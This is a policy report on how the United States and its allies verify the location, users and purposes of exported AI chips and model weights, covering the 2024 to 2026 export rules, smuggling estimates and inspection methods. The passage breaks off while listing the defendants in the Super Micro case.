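# Verifying how allied countries use and secure shared AI chips and models

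## What does a government need to know about the AI technology it shares with an ally?

Advanced AI chips are processors so well suited to training or running large AI models that governments control where they go. Most of those in dispute are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Engineers first made GPUs to draw 3D scenes in video games, as The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* explains, and AI developers adopted them because they can process huge amounts of data. Developers train large models on many GPUs at once. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system can hold 72 GPUs and weighs nearly two tons, according to Fortune. A data centre is a building where many such systems are wired together, powered and cooled. Training produces a file of model weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model can do. Anyone who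 copies that file can run the model without paying to train it.

The United States, the main supplier, wants partners to buy American hardware, but it bans the export of Nvidia's strongest GPUs to China because advanced AI has military applications. These aims are hard to reconcile once a chip is sold, because the chip keeps working for years and its owner can resell it, move it or rent it by the hour to somebody on another continent. Washington's approval of a buyer on delivery day is therefore weak evidence of who benefits a year later. The US Commerce Department's export control agency said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it made its newest rule because data centres in third countries should not become a way around restrictions that already cover physical shipments.

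The partner government needs many of the same facts. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry was checking press accounts of a Chinese company using Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Not having these facts can harm the host country. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the new rule, the Commerce Department warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and new licence requirements.

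### Four ways a transfer can go wrong

The buyer can pass the chips on to an unauthorised place or user (diversion). A party barred from buying the chips can rent the use of them where they are installed. Thieves can copy the model weights. The approved recipient can also use the chips at the approved site for a forbidden purpose, such as weapons design.

Suppose a data centre in a friendly country lists 10,000 chips in its inventory. Its licence names the building, bars customers with Chinese owners and forbids weapons work. An American developer also keeps a copy of its model there to serve local users.

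A government needs several kinds of evidence about an ally's data centre, because no single check detects every violation. If the centre should hold 10,000 chips and the operator has sold 2,000 to a broker, an inspector can discover this by counting. But a count would not reveal that the largest tenant is a start-up owned, through two holding companies, by a barred Chinese firm. Discovering that requires tracing the tenant's ownership. If an intruder uses an engineer's password to copy the model weights, even an inventory of files would show nothing missing, because the original file is still there. Detecting the theft requires examining the network's defences and records of outgoing data. If a genuine university laboratory uses its allotment for weapons research, an inspector would need evidence of the computing work itself. Conversely, a centre with legitimate tenants and excellent network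 security could still be secretly shipping chips elsewhere.

The first two failures resemble real cases. In the Malaysian case, according to the Wall Street Journal, Chinese engineers flew in with hard drives full of data in March 2025, planning to build AI models in Malaysian data centres and take the models home, which did not require moving any chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a company that may have combined renting with smuggling. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean firm, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented out computing power to the Chinese technology group Alibaba and others, which was generally legal. When Nvidia audited the firm in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had turned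 up "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even a complete count of the chips would not show how much of their computing power went to Chinese customers.

### Licences and verification

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient, often on conditions. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for civilian goods that also have military uses. It does so under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which still apply after the goods leave the country. A Malaysian reseller that ships a controlled server to China therefore breaks American law just as a Californian one would. BIS can fine the Malaysian firm on its own authority, but putting anyone on trial requires an indictment from the Justice Department and usually an extradition.

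For years this reach extended only to hardware. BIS had advised that selling computing power fell outside the EAR because the seller ships nothing to the customer, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The same rule removed the only export control written specifically for model weights. The Biden administration had introduced that control in January 2025, but no one ever enforced it.

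Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, define verification as obtaining information that determines, with a high degree of confidence, whether someone has violated export controls. They divide it into three kinds:

- End-location verification establishes whether the chips are still in authorised places.
- End-user verification establishes whether the companies that buy or gain access to the chips are legitimate.
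- End-use verification establishes whether anyone is using the computing power for a prohibited purpose.

These match three of the four failures. The scheme doesn't cover the fourth, weight theft, because a thief can steal the weights without changing the chips, the customers or their work. A government that wants assurance against theft has to examine how the data centre guards the weights and what sort of attacker its defences could withstand. End-use checks also have a weakness. Avellar and Grunewald concede that some of the most alarming uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may need only modest computing power, which a determined actor could find at home or on the black market.

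Verification differs from prevention, though the two overlap. A seller who investigates a customer's owners before signing a contract is verifying the end user, and can refuse the sale based on the findings. However, the investigation does not show what the customer does after delivery.

Punishment is a separate step that depends on officials choosing to act, and it can come long after an investigation begins. According to the official chronology in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and its agents carried out an on-site check with Singapore's police in June 2025. The Justice Department then took the lead, but the joint statement announcing the criminal investigation named no charges against the firm. In six other investigations, prosecutors have charged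 17 people with smuggling chips. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, four people familiar with the Commerce Department's enforcement arm allege that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies let dozens of Nvidia-related cases stall. Lutnick's spokesman calls any claim of interference "completely false". If the insiders are right, the checks produced leads that the department failed to pursue.

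### Which allies?

US export law sorts countries into groups rather than having a single category of "ally", and its terms vary with the item and the buyer. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters of advanced chips currently need a licence for three groups of countries that raise national security, missile technology or arms embargo concerns, including China. They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Thailand is included even though it is a US treaty ally. In those five countries, a company with an American parent is exempt if the exporter files reports, so two neighbouring data centres in Johor, Malaysia, can face different rules.

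Other partners have their own terms. The United Arab Emirates needs licences unless a deal involves only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Chip designers in Taiwan can qualify as "authorized", which lets them have advanced chips made abroad more easily, but designers in Israel cannot, even though Israel is one of Washington's closest partners.

A buyer in Japan or most of western Europe generally doesn't need a licence because of its location, although the limits on renting to Chinese companies apply worldwide. Without a licence, there are no licence conditions and no obvious point for the buyer to agree to inspections. The closest allies therefore usually face the fewest checks. This is a reasonable judgement of risk, but smugglers can also use the country lists to choose which destination to declare. Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people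 of using shell companies and forged documents to export 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, declaring Japan as the destination. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that 74 of the servers reached China. The case is still before the courts.

### How many chips have gone astray

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg News that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He argued in part that a two-ton system is hard to sneak across a border, and he added that customers knew the rules and monitored themselves.

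There was already a good deal of evidence of chip smuggling. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal had reported more than 70 distributors selling banned chips on online marketplaces, and a vendor had told the New York Times about a single order of 2,000 chips. The weight of the goods is little obstacle when they travel as ordinary freight. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald describes the usual pattern, in which a shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country before they go on to China under new labels.

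Huang changed his position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, testifying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he defends Nvidia more narrowly, saying he believes that it never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them and that no company can stop smuggling alone.

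Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate, puts the computing capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Newer chips outperform the H100, so the number of physical chips smuggled is lower.

Epoch AI's headline figure combines two estimates of how many AI chips were smuggled into China. The export-side estimate starts with cases alleged in indictments and the press, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch adjusted this total down for false or overstated allegations and up for undetected smuggling, and arrived at roughly 530,000. For the Chinese-side estimate, it multiplied the likely number of grey-market vendors by the volume each one handles, allowed for chips that bypass vendors, and got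 about 700,000.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI's central guess, based on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of diversion is detected, but its range runs from 10% to 80%. The estimate also relies heavily on two cases, Megaspeed and the alleged smuggling of servers made by the American firm Super Micro. They account for nearly nine-tenths of the listed total, and the accused dispute both. The model does allow for Megaspeed having diverted nothing.

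Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to a median of around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work into 2025. Epoch AI compares the three as follows, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
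| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Zakaria | To end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from the same source, so an error in that source could affect all three.

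Customs data offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* considers this gap consistent with smuggling on that route. C4ADS (2026) counted only the diverted shipments it could document. It found 50, worth about $13.4 million, and says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. US officials believe the total exceeds 115,000 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

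At the high end, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million GPUs, assuming that the GPUs account for all of the power. The count would be lower if SemiAnalysis's figure also includes the rest of the servers or the cooling. SemiAnalysis has not published a chip count, so its estimate is hard to compare with the others.

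Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power would be roughly a third of China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a larger total, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad. Epoch AI's median is closer to a quarter of that total, but it excludes the remotely used chips. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A complete record of where every exported chip is located would reveal the smuggled chips but not which chips abroad Chinese companies use remotely.

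## What do the rules require of foreign data centres?

The law now in force is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) interim final rule of 19 November 2026. Companies must obey an interim final rule as soon as it takes effect, but the agency still collects comments and may revise the text. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale takes that unusual credit as a sign that officials were split over whether to issue it.

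The rule doesn't ban remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network. A data centre in Europe can still buy American chips and rent them to ordinary customers, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. But a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives restricted companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore restricted even if all its staff live in Singapore.

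BIS reviews these licence applications case by case, but it presumes that it will refuse applications to sell the most tightly controlled chips directly to the same companies.

### The 12 million limit

The limit is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US regulatory measure of a chip's computing power. In simple terms, engineers take the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and multiply it by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, so the limit works out as:

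12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759 H100s

The limit is roughly 750 H100s, a threshold WilmerHale calls "notably low". If the imaginary data centre's 10,000 chips are all H100s, they total 158 million TPP, and a Chinese tenant that rents 8% of them is over the limit. With faster chips, a tenant would reach it with fewer of them. Aggregate TPP also doesn't account for time, so 800 H100s count the same whether the tenant rents them for a week or a year.

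BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several buildings. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) quotes the definition, under which linked sites share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". A tenant with 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Osaka would have a combined 12.6 million TPP if the network lets the two sites work as one.

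The rule is less clear about how to count several restricted customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s from the same operator, each has 7.9 million TPP, but together they have 15.8 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds no clear answer in the rule and advises operators to document whatever method they choose. A cautious operator would add the two totals together.

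A smaller data centre may need a licence too. Since October 2023, exporters have needed permission to send advanced chips to a third country "for" a restricted company. Holland & Knight explain that BIS now interprets this to include cases where the company remotely uses more than half of the data centre's total computing power. If a Chinese tenant uses 300 of a data centre's 400 H100s, the tenant has only 4.7 million TPP, but on BIS's reading the exporter still needed a licence.

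Many companies had understood the law differently. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that rentals fell outside its rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In the following decade, Southeast Asian countries became leading importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the idea that such deals had been illegal since 2023 without anyone noticing. BIS says companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about past deals "contestable", and lawyers also question whether BIS has the authority to regulate rentals at all.

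### Tracing the customer's customers

Because the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, BIS requires the supplier to get information about the data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks before shipping. In these checks, a seller or cloud provider looks into a customer's identity, ownership and purpose. The information must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt or apply for a licence.

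Holland & Knight think BIS may be counting a parent's control of a company as well as its ownership of it, which is a wider test than where the company has its headquarters. A start-up could have its head office in Dublin and mostly Irish shareholders, but a Chinese investor who appoints its board. A supplier that checked only its registered address would miss this.

The supplier also has to consider what an apparently acceptable customer does with the computing power. The licence requirement applies if the customer uses it to train models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or provides models to such a company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that "providing" could be read broadly. A Korean developer that rents 1,000 H100s and sells access to its chatbot to a Shanghai retailer might be covered on a literal reading. The data centre would have trouble finding this out because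 it has no contract with the retailer.

The rules will probably lead to many new contract terms. Katten recommend that operators ban resale to restricted companies, reserve the right to audit tenants and cut them off, and keep a running total of the TPP that each group of related customers can use across linked sites. They also advise lenders to check a borrower's compliance, since a data centre that loses its supply of chips may struggle to repay a loan.

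These duties continue after delivery. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer" of the chips within the country, even if they stay in the same racks. If a data centre lawfully installs 2,000 H100s in 2027 and signs a large Chinese tenant in 2028, the operator needs a licence before the tenant starts using them. A company that bought the data centre after the chips were installed but before the tenant signed would also need one, although it had no part in the original import. WilmerHale find no exception for American companies that run data centres abroad.

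When a supplier ships without a licence, it must tell the recipient that a later change of use requires BIS's permission. BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's checks (National Law Review, 2026). Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the obligation. American rules usually exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of US-controlled parts, but a company can't rely on that exemption if it knows the chips are going to a prohibited use.

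These requirements should catch a tenant whose Chinese parent appears in a company register, but they are weaker against deliberate concealment. A supplier mostly sees documents collected by the data centre, which in turn gets most of them from its tenants. If a tenant gives a false name for its owner, everyone further up the chain may pass it on in good faith.

### Existing contracts and recommender systems

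Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies when the rule appeared have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put the deadline at 17 February 2027 and note that an operator must hold the licence by then. An operator could therefore apply promptly and still miss the deadline if BIS is slow.

BIS did not define "significant volume", which probably means more than 12 million TPP. It also did not state clearly what law an operator would break by continuing without a licence. It warned only that the operator will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that the main penalty is losing access to new American chips. That is a serious threat to a data centre that plans to expand or replace its hardware, but a smaller one to an operator that has all the chips it wants, at least until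 they become obsolete.

Companies can supply computing power to a restricted customer without a licence if the customer uses it only for a "commercial recommender system", which is software that ranks, filters or suggests products or content, such as items on a shopping site or videos in a social media feed. Software that generates new text, images, audio, video or code doesn't qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers recommender systems less of a security threat. The supplier must still send BIS details including the customer's name, the aggregate total processing performance (TPP) and the checks it made.

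The exception is hard to verify because the same GPUs can switch between ranking videos and training a language model. BIS requires that the customer use the computing power exclusively for recommendations, but a supplier's filing can't prove that. Proving it would require evidence from inside the data centre of what the chips were doing. Katten also noticed that the rule contradicts itself. Its introduction allows operators to continue serving recommender systems for 90 days and then requires a licence, while the regulation exempts them without a time limit. The firm advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before they rely on it.

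### Five countries with stricter terms

Exporters generally need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the customer intends to do with them. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to this list. When deciding on a licence, BIS considers national security, how effective the destination country's export controls are, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian company's chance of getting chips therefore depends partly on the conduct of Malaysian customs officers. This gives the host government a reason to cooperate, but an honest company can suffer for its government's failings.

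An exporter that uses the exception for recipients with a US headquarters or parent must report its shipments to BIS by the first business day of the following month. National Law Review lists what the report contains:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any other end users
- the product's name, stock code, export classification and TPP
- the quantity and the date

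BIS can see from these reports how many chips American companies send to Johor each month, but not whether the chips are still there a year later. The list also has no serial numbers, which would help an inspector match a chip in a rack to a particular shipment. Separate legislation, the Chip Security Act, deals with checking where the chips are.

An American company that uses this exception must still obey the 12 million limit. If it builds a data centre in Thailand and wants to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese customer, it needs a licence. President Trump has also talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, but it is unclear what policy might follow.

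### The 2024 programme for trusted data centres

The November rule replaced a scheme that relied much more on data centres reporting directly to the US government. BIS had long run a validated end user programme, under which it approves foreign buyers in advance to receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. It originally covered companies in China and India. In October 2024 BIS extended it to data centres in any country to which exports of advanced chips needed a licence, except countries under an arms embargo.

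The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) required operators applying for this easier access to list their current and potential customers, unless a law or some other exceptional circumstance prevented it, and to describe any dealings with organisations on US blacklists. They also had to explain how they guarded the building and the network, which employees could enter, how they logged activity and how they would respond to an incident. Finally, they had to estimate how much computing power each type of use would need. Officials could compare these estimates with later records and question, for example, a hospital project that was using 2,000 chips when the operator had said it needed 50.

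Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments assessed the applications. They also considered whether the host government had given assurances that the data centre would use the technology safely and securely. A company could not give these assurances itself, so the host government had to approach Washington. This gave the government a responsibility for a private data centre that it would not have in an ordinary sale. A company with excellent security could therefore have trouble getting approved if the host government was slow or unwilling to give assurances.

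Approved operators had to report twice a year. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, a report had to include:

- an inventory of the chips and other goods received under the programme
- the date that each arrived and who received it
- a description of how the data centre was using its computing power
- a list of current customers and what they used it for

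The reports were due on 15 January and 15 July. Operators also had to agree in advance to on-site reviews by American officials, who could examine the records behind the reports. Operators could move chips within the country only to another of their own approved sites. BIS could add conditions, such as a cap on the computing power that an operator sold to companies of concern.

This combination covered the location of the chips, the identity of the users and the purpose of the work. But operators wrote the reports themselves, and the six months between reports was long enough to move a rack of servers and bring it back. BIS reviewed records "on a periodic basis" and did not commit to a schedule of visits. Participation was voluntary, and a company could apply for ordinary licences instead. If BIS stopped requiring a licence for a type of chip in the data centre's country, the special conditions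 on those chips also ended, although officials could still review the older records.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Three months later, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a much more ambitious plan, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips throughout the world, with exemptions for trusted buyers. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes three tiers of countries. The United States and 18 close partners were in the top tier and would have faced few limits. Countries under arms embargoes were in the bottom tier. Most of the world was in between and would have faced caps on the computing power it could import, although small orders were exempt. WilmerHale notes that the allowance for a small order was more than twice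 the present limit of 12 million TPP.

The rule divided validated end users into two types. A company from the top tier could become a universal validated end user and build data centres in many countries with a single approval. Other companies could apply as national validated end users, with an approval for one country at a time. According to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a universal validated end user could put no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the top tier. It also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before it moved chips between countries under its approval or built a data centre in a new one, which would have given BIS time to object.

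The rule controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private. Approved data centres would have had to meet security conditions and store such weights only in top-tier countries. Under the conditions published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, an operator could fine-tune a controlled model (train it further for a particular purpose) if this took no more than 25% of the computing operations used in the original training. Renting out chips to run finished models remained legal.

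In November 2026 BIS dropped this distinction. A restricted company that rents 800 H100s is over the limit whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. This is simpler to check, because an operator can count the chips it has rented out without looking at what they are used for. But the limit also applies to a lot of ordinary business use.

The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, and the security requirements for validated end users were to start a year after publication, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Industry and several partner governments objected. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis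 & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

The replacement took 18 months. Until then the old text stayed in the regulations, and CustomsMobile still showed the conditions for validated end users in August 2026. A foreign operator who looked up the law would have found detailed duties that BIS had promised not to enforce. But the operator could not safely ignore the whole text, because BIS had also said that some of the older chip controls still applied. The November rule removed the country tiers, the control on weights and the data centre validated end-user programme, but left the general validated end-user programme in place.

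### Between the two rules

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program to increase sales of American AI technology abroad. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for foreign customers, and the government can then help with financing and diplomacy. The companies must still follow export controls, so a package for a Malaysian customer needs the same licences as any other shipment.

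The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also relaxed its policy on direct sales to China. It had been refusing licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, but *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review in January. Steptoe gives the upper limits for this review as a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that there are enough of the chips for American customers. Exports of a product to China and Macau also can't exceed half the volume that goes to users in the United States.

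Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the Chinese recipient must screen its own customers so that no unauthorised party, such as a foreign military, can use the chips remotely. The recipient must also show that it has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance before export. According to Pillsbury, the laboratory may test a sample it chooses from the batch, and no company from China or another restricted country may control the laboratory.

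The laboratory test is the only one of these checks that doesn't rely on statements from the buyer or seller. It shows whether the chip is as weak as the exporter says, but not who uses it after it arrives in Shanghai.

The two policies can produce awkward results. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so a Chinese company could get permission to buy several thousand H200s for its own data centre while a Malaysian operator needed a licence to rent it 800. This isn't a contradiction, because BIS decides both cases individually, but an exporter to China has to meet some conditions, such as independent testing, that don't apply to a shipment to Germany.

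In March 2026 the administration considered a draft rule, closer to the 2024 programme, that would have tied large chip orders to inspections and to assurances from the buyer's government. The draft never took effect, and the November rule did not include a general requirement for inspections or assurances. Only the Emirates got separate treatment, in a rule of July 2026.

Congress was also considering a bill on chip rental, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to control access to chips through cloud services. The bill had support from some members of both parties and from BIS, which apparently thought it needed the new authority. WilmerHale reports that the bill has not become law. BIS acted in November under its existing powers, and a court might question whether those powers were sufficient, given that the agency had supported a new law.

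### Duties lost and duties added

Compared with the 2024 programme, the November rule covers far more data centres but gives the US government less direct information about each one.

| | Data centre validated end users, from October 2024 | All data centres, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | Operator sends BIS an inventory every six months | No regular inventory; exporters report some shipments monthly |
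| Customers | Operator sends BIS a list every six months | Suppliers and operators check ownership and keep records |
| Use of computing power | Operator describes it every six months | Operator must get a licence before exceeding the limit for restricted companies |
| On-site reviews | Operator agrees in advance | No general duty, though BIS can attach conditions to a licence |
| Host government | Assurances count towards approval | BIS considers its cooperation when it licenses exports to the five countries |

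The biggest loss is operators' advance consent to inspections. The old programme would have offered a data centre in a country like Malaysia a clear deal, with faster deliveries in return for regular reporting. If BIS suspected that chips had left the building, it could have relied on the operator's promise to allow a review. BIS can still ask for similar terms in an individual licence, but the company won't know them in advance.

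The main gain is the duty to trace customers. Before November, a German data centre could rent 5,000 H100s to a subsidiary of a Chinese company without American officials or suppliers necessarily asking about it. Now Nvidia or a server maker must ask before it ships more chips, and it takes a legal risk if it accepts a vague answer. Suppliers therefore check tenants across thousands of commercial relationships, more than BIS could ever investigate itself. However, suppliers want to sell more chips to the customers they are checking. The companies also keep the records unless BIS asks for them, so an official looking for a pattern across several countries would have to collect them one firm at a time.

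Nothing replaced the control on model weights. The operator of an allied data centre needs to know whether a Chinese tenant is renting more than 750 H100s, but the November rule sets no standard for protecting an American developer's model kept there. The developer has to arrange that protection by contract.

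## How do inspectors check that the chips are where they should be?

The November rule ended the programme under which data centres agreed in advance to inspections. BIS still sends officers abroad to look for particular shipments, and exporters also make their own checks, as Nvidia did at Megaspeed. Every check compares a record of the chips that should be at a site with evidence of the chips that are there, and someone who has diverted chips can falsify the record or the evidence.

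### Tracing a chip through its papers

In the cheapest check, which needs no travel, an auditor picks a random sample of exported chips and traces each one through the documents from the manufacturer to the data centre. As Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the auditor first compares the licence, purchase order, invoice, customs filing and the buyer's statement of intended use, looking for differences in the parties, quantities or destination. The auditor then checks these against the shipping records, including the carrier's tracking data, the receiving warehouse's log and the bill of lading or air waybill, which describes the cargo and names the parties.

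If everything matches, the auditor knows that the exporter had permission and that somebody recorded a delivery. The recipient has to do little more than hand over its receiving records. However, the records get harder to follow with each resale. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. An American auditor usually can't see a foreign reseller's books without help from the reseller's government. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think document checks are most useful for confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers.

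Smugglers also forge papers. Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in a case involving $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said the shipping documents described such goods as adapters and computer servers, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). If every document repeats the false description, an auditor who only compares documents will find nothing wrong.

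### BIS end-use checks

BIS calls its visits "end-use checks", although they also cover where the goods are and who has them. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, says BIS can make a pre-license check before the goods leave or a post-shipment verification after they arrive. A pre-license check might reveal that a supposed data centre is an empty office, but it can't show where the chips will go later.

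The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Analysts search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments.
2. They notify the foreign government, the company or both, and officers arrange the visit with the US embassy.
3. An officer goes to the shipment's final destination and collects evidence.
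4. The analyst records the result within five days and recommends a rating, which a supervisor reviews.
5. If the result is bad, the analyst puts the parties on a watch list and takes further action.

Some of the officers live abroad. Others are special agents who travel from the United States under the Bureau of Industry and Security's Sentinel Program.

A "favorable" rating means the recipient is using the goods as the licence and the rules allow. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation, and the analyst should open an investigative lead. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or nobody could find it. The analyst should then nominate the company for the Unverified List, which makes it harder for it to buy American goods. A visit takes up some of an honest recipient's staff time, and even an honest recipient could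 lose its suppliers if it can't account for a shipment.

In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, officers made 676 checks relating mainly to Russia or Belarus. They rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified, so they failed to finish a check more than twice as often as they found signs of a violation. These figures don't measure how much diversion there was, because analysts were supposed to choose risky shipments and a well-staged deception would count as favorable.

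The auditors found that analysts chose shipments inconsistently. One looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years. Analysts also didn't always open a lead after an unfavorable result. In a separate audit of checks in China and Hong Kong, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found that managers had not ensured that officers carried out the open verifications it reviewed. Neither audit covered AI chips in allied countries, but BIS uses the same kind of check there.

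The advance notice in the second step is also a weakness, because it gives a dishonest company time to prepare. Without notice, though, officers may not be let in.

### Counting chips on site

For a thorough inspection, Avellar and Grunewald would have the data centre send its licence, receiving logs, a map of the racks and an inventory with serial numbers before the visit, and name the employees who will accompany the inspectors. During the visit, the inspectors would photograph a random sample of chips and check their serial numbers against the records.

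BIS often lacks a good list of its own showing which chips should be at a site. Its licence applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received over the years, but not how many are in the building now. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Even without a list, a visit can reveal a problem, such as when a company has bought 20,000 chips but its only building has room for 3,000.

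A successful count shows that chips with the right labels were in the building that day. It is more intrusive for the recipient than a document check, because outsiders enter secure halls and learn their layout. An operator with other customers also has to protect their equipment and data during the visit.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment that describes how people inside the supply chain allegedly defeated both company audits and a BIS inspection. They charged three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian maker of AI servers:

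- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, senior vice president and board member
- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office
- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer"

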